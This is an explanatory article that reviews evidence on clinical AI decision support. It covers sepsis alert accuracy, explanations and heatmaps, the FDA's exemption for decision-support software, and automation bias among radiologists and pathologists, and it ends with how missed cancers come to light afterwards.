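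These rates are easier to compare as counts. In the first Michigan study, about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The model caught 22 of them (33 percent) and wrongly flagged 159 of the other 934 (17 percent). The table gives the same calculation for each evaluation, counting each stay or emergency visit once.

| Model and hospitals | Sepsis cases per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Missed | Falsely flagged | False per correct |
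|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan | 66 | 22 | 44 | 159 | 7 |
| Second version, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 | 7 |
| Second version, Oregon | 64 | 38 | 26 | 112 | 3 |
| Second version, Emory | 35 | 21 | 14 | 58 | 3 |
| Second version, MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 7 | 39 | 4 |
| Second version, Tufts | 33 | 20 | 13 | 120 | 6 |
| Second version, Mass General Brigham | 29 | 24 | 5 | 187 | 8 |

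The two Michigan rows use different definitions of sepsis and different thresholds, so they can't show how much the software improved. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared both versions on the same patients, and the second was better at all four health systems. At the threshold that caught 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of the second version's flags were correct, compared with 7 to 14 percent of the first's. Even with the second version, a doctor has to see four to nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

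The table also slightly overstates how well the second version performed. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the software caught only about 42 percent of cases there.

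A hospital also can't copy another hospital's threshold. The threshold that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. The researchers suspect the software is better at finding sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a complicated stay. At Emory, 72 percent of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39 percent at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured how well each score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

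The table counts patients, but the software produces a new score every 15 minutes during a stay, so one patient can cause many false alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues checked each prediction against the next eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every correct one, instead of six. They also tested silencing the system for eight hours after each alert, and the AUC fell to 0.53. They explain that an early false alert can silence a later correct one. Wong and colleagues still recommend silencing because it greatly reduced the number of alerts at their hospitals. A hospital would have to test silencing on its own patients before relying on it.

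Even afterwards, doctors may not agree on which sepsis alerts were correct. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions of sepsis to the same patients and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. An alert can therefore be correct under the definition used in research and false under the one used for hospital quality reports.

### Can doctors sort the alerts?

Doctors can still examine the patient, which may help them separate correct alerts from false ones. The best-known evidence comes from another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Henry and colleagues (2022) studied how clinicians at five hospitals responded to its alerts over two years. The clinicians evaluated 89 percent of the alerts and confirmed 38 percent of those.

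In a companion study of the same system, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, after adjustment for severity. The study was prospective but did not randomize which alerts clinicians confirmed promptly. Clinicians may have confirmed fastest when the signs were clearest, and those patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

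Everyone in the comparison group had sepsis, including some patients whose alerts clinicians had dismissed. So clinicians rejected some correct alerts even though they could examine the patient. A radiologist can also dismiss a real nodule, but it stays on the image for someone else to find. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert in a patient who looks well may be wrong even though she judged the available evidence correctly.

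It can still make sense for a clinician to rely on software with a good record when she can't check the individual output. Fok and Weld call this kind of reliance appropriate when she follows the AI in cases where it is expected to do better than she would. For a sepsis score, she needs to know how well the software performs on similar patients in the same hospital. Someone has to measure that performance, which a doctor can't do by reviewing one alert at a time.

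### Whether explanations help

When doctors can't check an AI's output, developers often propose explaining it. In its article on lessons from other specialties, the American College of Radiology recommends heatmaps and similar tools so that radiologists can "understand and verify what the AI model sees". A heatmap is a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image most influenced the output.

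*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. On their own, they were right 73 percent of the time. A reasonably accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps.

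The researchers also showed the clinicians an AI with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. Its advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which should have been a warning, but they reduced the loss by only 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from heatmaps, and clinicians might take more care with real patients.

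Fok and Weld argue that results like this occur because an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They add that most explanations only describe how the AI reached it. A heatmap can draw a radiologist's attention to a nodule that she then recognises. But if it highlights part of a normal mammogram to explain a high cancer risk, she still has no way to judge the risk. An AI can also give plausible reasons for a wrong answer or bad reasons for a right one, so even when the heatmap is clearly wrong, she has to read the scan herself to find the answer.

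Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well with the AI when it gave no explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made these judgments themselves and could see the results when they did. The five successes were in tasks such as mazes and trivia questions. The study of sepsis treatment was among the failures.

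A more basic problem with heatmaps is that they can also vary between networks that do the same task. Hildt describes a study in which three neural networks graded the severity of Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI, each with an accuracy above 82 percent. A common explanation method highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. A radiologist checking the grade would have to look in different places depending on which network the hospital had bought. The method also only approximates how each network reaches its grade, so a highlighted region may not be what the network used.

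In another of Hildt's cases, a randomised trial in Copenhagen, software analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers when it detected a possible cardiac arrest, but gave no explanation. It was faster than the dispatchers and missed fewer cases, but dispatchers who received its alerts didn't recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't. Hildt thinks they may have distrusted alerts they couldn't check or been put off by the many false alarms, but nobody has studied the reasons.

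She cites researchers who suggest that explanations could make dispatchers more willing to follow such alerts. That might save lives here, because the software caught cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed. But if the explanations don't help them tell correct alerts from false ones, dispatchers will follow more of both and send more ambulances to people who don't need them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the software's accuracy and the number of spare ambulances.

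### The American exemption for reviewable software

US law also gives weight to whether a clinician can review software's reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software isn't a medical device, and so doesn't need the FDA's authorisation, if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a sensor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or clinical guidelines.
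3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Image analysis fails the first criterion even if a doctor can easily check the result. In its guidance, the FDA gives the example of software that determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule. The FDA also counts pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images, and an ECG tracing as a pattern. A program that drafts a summary from a radiologist's written findings can avoid enforcement, but it remains a regulated device if it analyses the image.

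A sepsis alert can meet the first criterion because it can work from ordinary information in the patient's record. The guidance still lists it as a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, which makes automation bias more likely.

Reviewing the basis for a recommendation is also different from checking whether it is right. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the software's inputs, its general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The guidance gives the example of software that uses the radiologist's report and the patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. This software fails the criterion because the developer doesn't disclose enough about the inputs, the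 training and validation data, or the variables that influenced the result. The developer could fix all of this by disclosing more. The doctor would then know better whether the software suits her patients in general, but she might still be unable to tell whether it is right about a particular patient.

The FDA's approach to software that predicts heart risk shows the same gap. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that predicts cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking status, blood pressure and blood test results. It still oversees software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A doctor can't verify either prediction when she reads it, although she has more time to think about the longer-term one.

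When the FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, it made urgency a reason for software to fail the fourth criterion instead of the third. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to urgent decisions is unchanged, and that the FDA still hasn't made clear which decisions count as urgent. The agency made the revisions without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

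The more important change is that the FDA says it won't enforce device rules for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate." Such software still fails the third criterion, but it must meet the others. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency doesn't define "clinically appropriate."

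Some recommendations could be harder to check when the AI doesn't show the alternatives. Fok and Weld consider a maze with three exits, where the software has to find the nearest one. They expect that drawing only the path to the recommended exit wouldn't help users much, because users would still have to work out the other two paths before they could compare all three. They haven't tested this, but a doctor who sees one recommended antibiotic is in a similar position, because she has to think of the alternatives herself to check whether it is the only appropriate choice.

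## Whether the clinician still judges independently

A radiologist who can check every part of a scan may still look less carefully because the software marked nothing on it. This automation bias reduces independence, which is the extent to which a clinician's chance of catching an AI error stays the same after she has seen the AI's output.

Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, gave Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example of why independent judgment matters. In it, an AI tool detects 95 percent of the lung nodules on chest CT, and radiologists detect 90 percent. Langlotz says a radiologist will still find some of the nodules the tool missed, so he disagrees with people who would conclude that the tool should replace radiologists.

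How many she finds depends on her independence. Suppose there are 100 nodules and she accepts all 95 of the tool's correct marks. If $q$ is her chance of finding a nodule that the tool left unmarked, together they find

$$95 + 5q$$

If she finds these five as reliably as any others, $q$ is 0.9 and she recovers 4.5 of them on average. If the missing marks make her search less carefully and $q$ falls to 0.2, she recovers one on average. The pair still does slightly better than the tool alone, but her review has lost more than three quarters of its value.

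A $q$ of 0.9 is probably too high even for a fully independent reader, because the nodules that software misses may be faint ones that people overlook too. If that reader would find only half of them without the software, 0.5 is the right benchmark. To measure independence, researchers therefore need to know how the same readers perform on the same cases without AI.

People and software do miss different things. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, at least one human first reader missed 15 of 95 breast cancers, and the AI missed eight. Four of the 15 showed up only as an asymmetry or a denser patch, a kind of cancer the AI never missed. Seven of the AI's eight were masses. (Several people read each mammogram, so the humans had more chances to miss something, and the totals don't show that the AI was better.)

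A radiologist has to use the software's correct marks and still search the rest of the scan as if it were unread. If she ignored the software, her judgment would be fully independent, but she would find only 90 nodules.

### Experiments in radiology

The best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

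*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. However, another review, *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), reports that experts were as susceptible as trainees when the AI wrongly downgraded a finding.

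These figures compare readings made with correct advice to readings made with incorrect advice. The radiologists didn't rate the mammograms without advice, so the experiment can't show how many they would have got right alone. Some of the gap may come from the benefit of correct suggestions. The readings also had no consequences for patients, and the fake AI was wrong far more often than products in clinical use.

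In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history made the radiologists more accurate, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. A radiologist who does this becomes too confident when the AI agrees with her, since both may have made the same mistake. The researchers concluded that it is usually better to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist using the AI.

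An average can also hide large differences between people. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI didn't reliably predict whom the AI would help, but inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists perform worse. A department that exempts senior staff from precautions against automation bias may therefore exempt the wrong people.

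*Automation bias in action*, published by Taib, Partridge and colleagues in July 2026, comes closest to measuring $q$. The study tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), who had a median of 14 years' experience. They interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. At these rates, readers using AI would catch about two of Langlotz's five missed nodules, compared with about three and a half without it.

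The eye tracking may explain this, since AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. The AI's false alarms did much less harm. Readers dismissed enough of them to keep good specificity, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), which makes sense because false marks are easier to check than missed findings. But the study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop in a real clinic could be much smaller.

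AI can also direct a reader's attention to the right place. In a 2025 eye-tracking study, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without a commercial AI product. With the AI, they looked longer at the areas around lesions and their AUC rose by 4 percent, although Hall (2025) reports no difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. These results are compatible with those of Taib and colleagues, because a study that averages over all cases mostly measures how readers perform when the AI is right. Readers can improve in those cases while becoming worse at catching the AI's rare errors.

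Whether clinicians still judge independently matters more as the AI becomes more accurate. The same radiology review describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which 30 radiologists and residents read 120 chest X-rays. A more accurate AI improved their performance more but also made them more likely to accept its suggestions.

Even so, AI that weakens independence can still benefit patients overall. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the usual reading by two people. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the usual reading found 5.0. If readers had been missing many cancers because the AI hadn't flagged them, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be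 due to chance. The trial didn't measure how often readers caught the AI's errors, but any automation bias was too small to cancel the gain.

### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 pathologists, pathology residents and other laboratory staff on estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this number because some genetic tests are unreliable if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the same people estimated the same images again, this time with a real AI's estimate on the screen. About half of the AI's estimates were highly accurate, and many of the others were poor.

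The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum for one common genetic test. The AI-aided round produced 560 estimates. In 38 of them, someone who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. The paper reports this as a 7 percent rate of automation bias. That rate is a share of all AI-aided estimates, so the share of initially correct estimates that became wrong must be higher. In another 29 cases, the AI's advice corrected a mistake.

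Among these switches, the AI did slightly more harm than good, yet the participants' estimates became more accurate on average. Without time pressure, their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points. Both can be true because a small shift near 25 percent can change the decision, while a large improvement from 80 to 65 percent leaves it the same.

The experiment also can't show that the AI caused all 38 switches. Pathologists vary a lot on this task, and some would have given a different answer two weeks later without any advice. If the second answer happened to fall on the same side of 25 percent as the AI's, the switch counted as automation bias. A second unaided round would have shown how often this happens.

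The pathologists made half of their estimates under a ten-second countdown. They switched to wrong answers 19 times in 280 both with and without it, but those answers were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

In 2026, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same data again to look for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. A common measure of this is the weight of advice,

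$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

where $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate. For example, suppose a sample contains 20 percent tumour cells and a pathologist estimates 20 percent. The AI says 40, and she settles on 30. Her $w$ is 0.5, and although she rejected half of the AI's error, she has crossed the 25 percent line and the laboratory may run a test it shouldn't trust.

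The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the participant's own earlier estimate did, and the countdown strengthened the AI's influence. Participants who had more experience, or who were more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

A clinician who moves her estimate halfway towards the AI's will usually reduce her error if the AI is about as accurate as she is and makes different mistakes. But half of each AI error then carries over into her estimate. A pathologist can therefore make good use of the AI as a source of information and still be a poor check on it. A hospital that relies on her review as a safeguard needs to know whether she catches the AI's errors.

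### Missed cancers in throat biopsies

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), a French study, tested a harder diagnosis. Eight pathologists read 115 biopsy slides from the larynx twice, once with AI and once without, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The tissue ranged from normal, through low-grade and high-grade precancerous changes, to invasive cancer. The AI gave a diagnosis, a confidence score and a heatmap.

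With AI, the pathologists' sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7 to 88.8 percent, but they still missed cancer in 35 of 312 readings. The AI also missed it in 19 of those. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had made the correct diagnosis without AI, which makes these the clearest cases of over-reliance. In the other 14, the pathologist had also missed the cancer without AI, so the AI's error can't have been the only reason.

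The AI missed six of the 39 cancer slides, so there were 48 readings in which a pathologist could have caught its mistake. They caught it in 29, or 60 percent. Without AI they would have caught at most 34, or 71 percent, because they missed the cancer in 14 of the 48 readings both with and without it. The pathologists therefore lost some independence, but not much, and the loss may have been smaller than these figures suggest if the AI prompted some of them to look harder.

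Pathologists also missed cancers by disagreeing with the AI. In 15 readings, the AI correctly diagnosed invasive cancer, mostly with high confidence, but the pathologist diagnosed a high-grade precancerous change. By comparison, five errors were clearly due to over-reliance on the AI. If the hospital had warned all the pathologists to trust the AI less, it might have prevented some of those five errors but caused more like the 15.

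As in mammography, false alarms were easier to correct. The AI misclassified three slides of high-grade precancerous tissue as cancer, and the pathologists corrected all three. This is a small sample, but it is consistent with the results of Taib and colleagues.

### Skin images and written cases

In dermatology, *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) tested clinicians on images of skin lesions. Clinicians with good AI support were more accurate than either clinicians or the AI alone, and the least experienced gained the most. But when the researchers made the AI give misleading answers, it misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts. The experiment predates the radiology studies, so dermatologists already had evidence of the problem from their own specialty.

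Similar problems arise when the AI gives a diagnosis in words. Sánchez describes a trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI. Half were offered a language model's ordinary suggestions on six written cases, and the others were offered suggestions with serious errors in three of the six. Consulting the model was optional, but the physicians with the faulty version reasoned less accurately.

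Another trial shows the opposite risk. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half of them use the language model GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with GPT-4, 74 percent for those without it, and 92 percent for GPT-4 alone. The doctors with access evidently missed much of the model's potential benefit. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or asked it poor questions, but the trial didn't measure why.

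Doctors also follow bad advice from people. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A second human reader who sees the first reader's opinion may therefore lose some independence, and replacing software with a colleague wouldn't by itself solve the problem.

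### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The experiments on pathologists and radiologists measured different things. The 7 percent automation bias figure for pathologists therefore can't be compared directly with the drop of up to 60 percentage points in radiologists' accuracy, and the two results don't show that pathologists resist automation bias better.

| Task | How often the AI was wrong | Comparison | Result |
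|---|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | 12 of 40 | Same readers with correct suggestions | Correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% (least experienced) |
| Finding breast cancers | Deliberately often | Same readers without AI | Sensitivity on missed cancers fell from 71% to 39% |
| Estimating tumour cells | Many of the 20 images | Same people two weeks earlier | 38 of 560 estimates switched from right to wrong |
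| Diagnosing throat biopsies | 6 of 39 cancers missed | Same readers without AI | 5 correct cancer diagnoses lost |
| Diagnosing written cases | 3 of 6 | Other doctors with unaltered advice | Less accurate reasoning |

In the biopsy study, the rate of lost diagnoses depends heavily on the denominator. The five lost diagnoses are 0.5 percent of all 920 AI-aided readings, 1.6 percent of the readings of cancer slides, and 10 percent of the readings in which the AI missed the cancer. They are at least 15 percent of the readings in which the AI missed a cancer that the pathologist had found when working alone. Rosbach and colleagues calculated their 7 percent as a share of all AI-aided readings.

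A rate calculated from all readings also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the tumour-cell software had made half as many errors, the 7 percent would probably have fallen by about half, even if the pathologists were just as easy to mislead. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies in other specialties found rates of 6 to 11 percent. But without knowing how often those systems were wrong, we can't conclude from the similar rates that doctors in these specialties are equally independent.

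The weight of advice comes closer to a common measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a study of general practitioners who assessed patients' cancer risk with AI and gave its advice an average weight of 0.54. On a related scale, the pathologists' reliance was 0.49 without a countdown and 0.55 with one. That scale counts any change of mind as reliance, even a change away from the advice, so some of the pathologists' score may be ordinary inconsistency. Neither scale measures how well doctors tell good advice from bad. A doctor who always moves halfway toward the AI's recommendation gets the same average score as one who fully accepts half of the recommendations and rejects the others, but the second could be a much better supervisor if the recommendations she rejects are the bad ones.

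Experiments in radiology, pathology, dermatology and written diagnosis have found that wrong AI advice misleads some trained clinicians. It is reasonable to expect the same in other specialties, but not to assume the same percentages. All of these experiments used stored images or written cases rather than live procedures such as endoscopy.

### The right category but the wrong next step

AI can change how a clinician acts on a diagnosis even when the diagnosis stays correct. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents in Turkey 15 invented breast-imaging cases, described in writing without images. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either reasonable or wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents assigned each case a BI-RADS category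 and then chose the next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

With wrong estimates, the share of correct management choices fell from 84.0 to 67.3 percent. The share of correct categories fell less, from 72.7 to 62.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Among residents in their first three years, correct management fell from 77.3 to 45.3 percent and correct categories from 57.3 to 38.7 percent. The results of residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, hardly changed.

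In 18 of the 93 answers (19.4 percent) that had the correct category despite a wrong AI estimate, the resident still followed the AI on management. An audit of the categories alone would have passed all 18. Many residents seem to have sensed a problem, because their median confidence in the AI was 2 out of 5 when its estimate was wrong, compared with 4 when it was right.

The paper reports that the reverse, a wrong category with correct management, happened in only 4.3 percent of evaluations, and concludes that management is the weaker point. That figure doesn't fit the paper's totals. With wrong estimates, residents chose the correct management 101 times and the correct category 93 times, so answers with only the management right must have outnumbered those with only the category right by eight. The comparison of 19.4 with 4.3 percent therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion, though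 the larger fall in correct management is still some evidence for it.

Written cases may also make experienced residents look more resistant to the AI's influence than they would be in a reading room. The description already contained the suspicious finding, so a low risk estimate from the AI could not lead anyone to overlook it. The breast-screening readers in the eye-tracking study had many more years of experience, but they had to find the cancers themselves.

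Like radiologists, clinicians in other specialties make a diagnosis and then decide what to do about it. A dermatologist might correctly judge a mole suspicious but postpone the biopsy because an app reports a low risk. Researchers who copy the radiology experiments should therefore record what clinicians decide to do as well as what they diagnose.

### Recording a judgement first

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues cite several studies recommending that clinicians write down their own decision before they see the AI's. In Langlotz's example, a radiologist who did this would search the whole scan without knowing which nodules the AI had missed. She would be as likely to find them as she would without the AI, provided she didn't later delete a finding because the AI disagreed.

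In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 40 radiographers, who take X-rays, and 54 students looked at X-rays of arms and hands and decided whether anything was abnormal. They then saw the AI's heatmap and diagnosis and could change their answers. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or when students were looking at abnormal X-rays. Because everyone judged first, the study can't show whether this order works better than seeing the AI first.

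In another study that Dusunceli Atman and colleagues describe, ten radiology residents read mammograms alone and then with AI. The AI changed their final category in 9.7 percent of readings and their confidence, usually upwards, in 19.2 percent. When only their confidence changed, the residents attributed the change to trust in the AI, rather than another look at the finding, in 83.4 percent of cases. Recording a category before seeing the AI's output may therefore protect that category without making anyone examine the image again.

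A first judgement is useful even if it doesn't prevent errors, because it shows when the AI has changed someone's mind. The French researchers could identify the five lost cancer diagnoses only because the same pathologists had also read the slides without AI. But looking twice takes the clinician longer, and she might rush the first reading if she knows the AI will follow.

### Keeping the readings separate

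Breast screening programmes can hide the AI's output from the first human readers. The radiology review describes a programme in which two people read each mammogram as usual. If neither wanted to recall the woman but the AI flagged her mammogram, a third person made the final decision. The programme found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. The AI couldn't influence the first two readers, but it could influence the third.

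Many specialties lack the staff and procedures this arrangement needs. As *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* explains, the NHS already has two people read every mammogram and a process for settling disagreements. A dermatologist who runs a clinic alone has no second reader and no such process. She could still record her opinion of a mole before opening the AI's result, but she would have to settle any disagreement herself. Even the NHS has difficulty finding enough readers, because the UK has 30 percent fewer radiologists than it needs.

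### Confidence scores, explanations and training

After the 2023 mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Nina Kottler also wants AI tools to show a confidence score, so that a radiologist who sees a low one will look more closely.

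The French pathologists already had such scores. The AI gave a low confidence score to all six of the cancers it missed, but the less experienced pathologists still followed some of its wrong diagnoses, despite a tutorial and a written guide. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues now suggest a pop-up alert for low scores, which they haven't tested. Their study had no comparison group without scores, so it can't rule out that the scores prevented some other errors. But these mistakes suggest that displaying a score doesn't ensure people will use it.

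Explanations are the closest thing to a remedy that researchers have tested in more than one specialty, but the results conflict. In one study, six breast radiologists reading 200 mammograms showed automation bias in 36.1 percent of the cases with deliberately wrong AI advice. With heatmaps, this fell to about 17 percent, according to Human-AI Coevolution, a website that summarises such research. But Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues cite another mammography study in which explanations didn't help, and in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps made little difference to hospital clinicians using a biased AI. Six radiologists at one hospital are too few to outweigh the other two studies. The breast radiologists may also have found it easier than the hospital clinicians to check what the heatmaps highlighted.

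Training is the easiest remedy to recommend for every specialty, but in Qazi's trial faulty advice still misled physicians who had all completed 20 hours of it. The training may have helped, because untrained physicians might have done even worse. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the training as well as the advice, and give some physicians no advice.

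## Whether errors come to light afterwards

The researchers in these experiments knew the right answers beforehand, so they could count how often clinicians followed wrong advice. A hospital using AI on patients learns the right answers later, if at all. Without those answers, the hospital can't tell whether training, confidence scores or any other precaution has reduced its errors.

### How radiologists find out

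A biopsy or later scan often shows whether a suspicious finding was cancer. But women whose mammograms look normal don't get biopsies, so researchers have to wait to see whether cancer is diagnosed later. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* ran software on 257,671 stored Danish mammograms from 2014 to 2018, and counted a mammogram as cancer-free only if the woman had no breast cancer diagnosis in the next 24 months.

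An interval cancer is one that appears after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. A woman who finds a lump may go to a different hospital, and the clinic that read her mammogram might never hear about it. The clinic can find out about these cancers if someone links its screening records to a cancer registry, which records diagnoses across a region or country.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* covers 1,254 breast cancers. The software gave its highest risk score to 92.7 percent of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 40.0 percent of the interval cancers. A clinic that checked the software only against cancers its own radiologists had found would therefore estimate its sensitivity at about 93 percent, compared with 79.9 percent when interval cancers are included.

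Some interval cancers aren't reading errors, because the tumour grew quickly or didn't show up on the image. Stored images help radiologists distinguish these cancers from missed ones. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked again at the screening images of 46 interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had missed eight, that 19 had shown only minimal signs, and that 19 had shown no visible sign. The reviewers knew that every woman had developed cancer, which makes faint signs easier to see, so eight may be an overestimate.

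Stored images can also show when software was right by luck. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* includes 18 interval cancers. The software had given an intermediate or elevated risk score to the examinations for ten of them, but in seven of those ten it had marked the wrong part of the breast. An audit of the scores alone would have credited it with detecting ten cancers instead of three.

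### Early computer-aided detection

The mammography software that the FDA approved in 1998 spread before anyone had good evidence of this kind. American radiologists used it on fewer than 5 percent of screening mammograms in 2001, but its use grew quickly after Medicare raised its payment for the software in 2002, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). The early studies in its favour had measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms, but not what radiologists did with the marks. On the most optimistic view, the software would help find one more cancer per 1,000 women. Lehman and colleagues point out that it would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks that radiologists would have to dismiss.

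*Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) is the study of 43 clinics in which biopsies rose by about 20 percent. The researchers knew which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of screening, so they could calculate sensitivity as well as count biopsies. At the clinics that adopted the software, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but the rise could have been due to chance.

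Lehman and colleagues later linked 625,625 digital mammograms to tumour registries and identified 3,159 breast cancers within a year. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without the software. Among the 107 radiologists who used it only some of the time, sensitivity was 83.3 percent with the software and 89.6 percent without it. The researchers advise caution about this difference because it comes from a subgroup. These radiologists also read most of their mammograms with the software and often read the rest at different sites, so the patients may have differed.

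Automation bias would explain a drop like this. In an earlier study that Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to act on visible lesions without calcium deposits if the software had left them unmarked. In AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, the radiologist Wendie Berg suspected the same thing about another of Fenton's studies. She thought radiologists might have grown complacent as the software improved and stopped following up subtle masses, which it marks less well than calcifications.

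A randomised trial in England had a better result. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* reports that one reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers without it found 199. The single readers recalled slightly more women. This is hard to reconcile with the American results, since two readers usually find more cancers than one. The English trial used film mammograms, and its readers knew they were in a trial. The software also replaced a second reader, whereas American clinics added it to a single reader.

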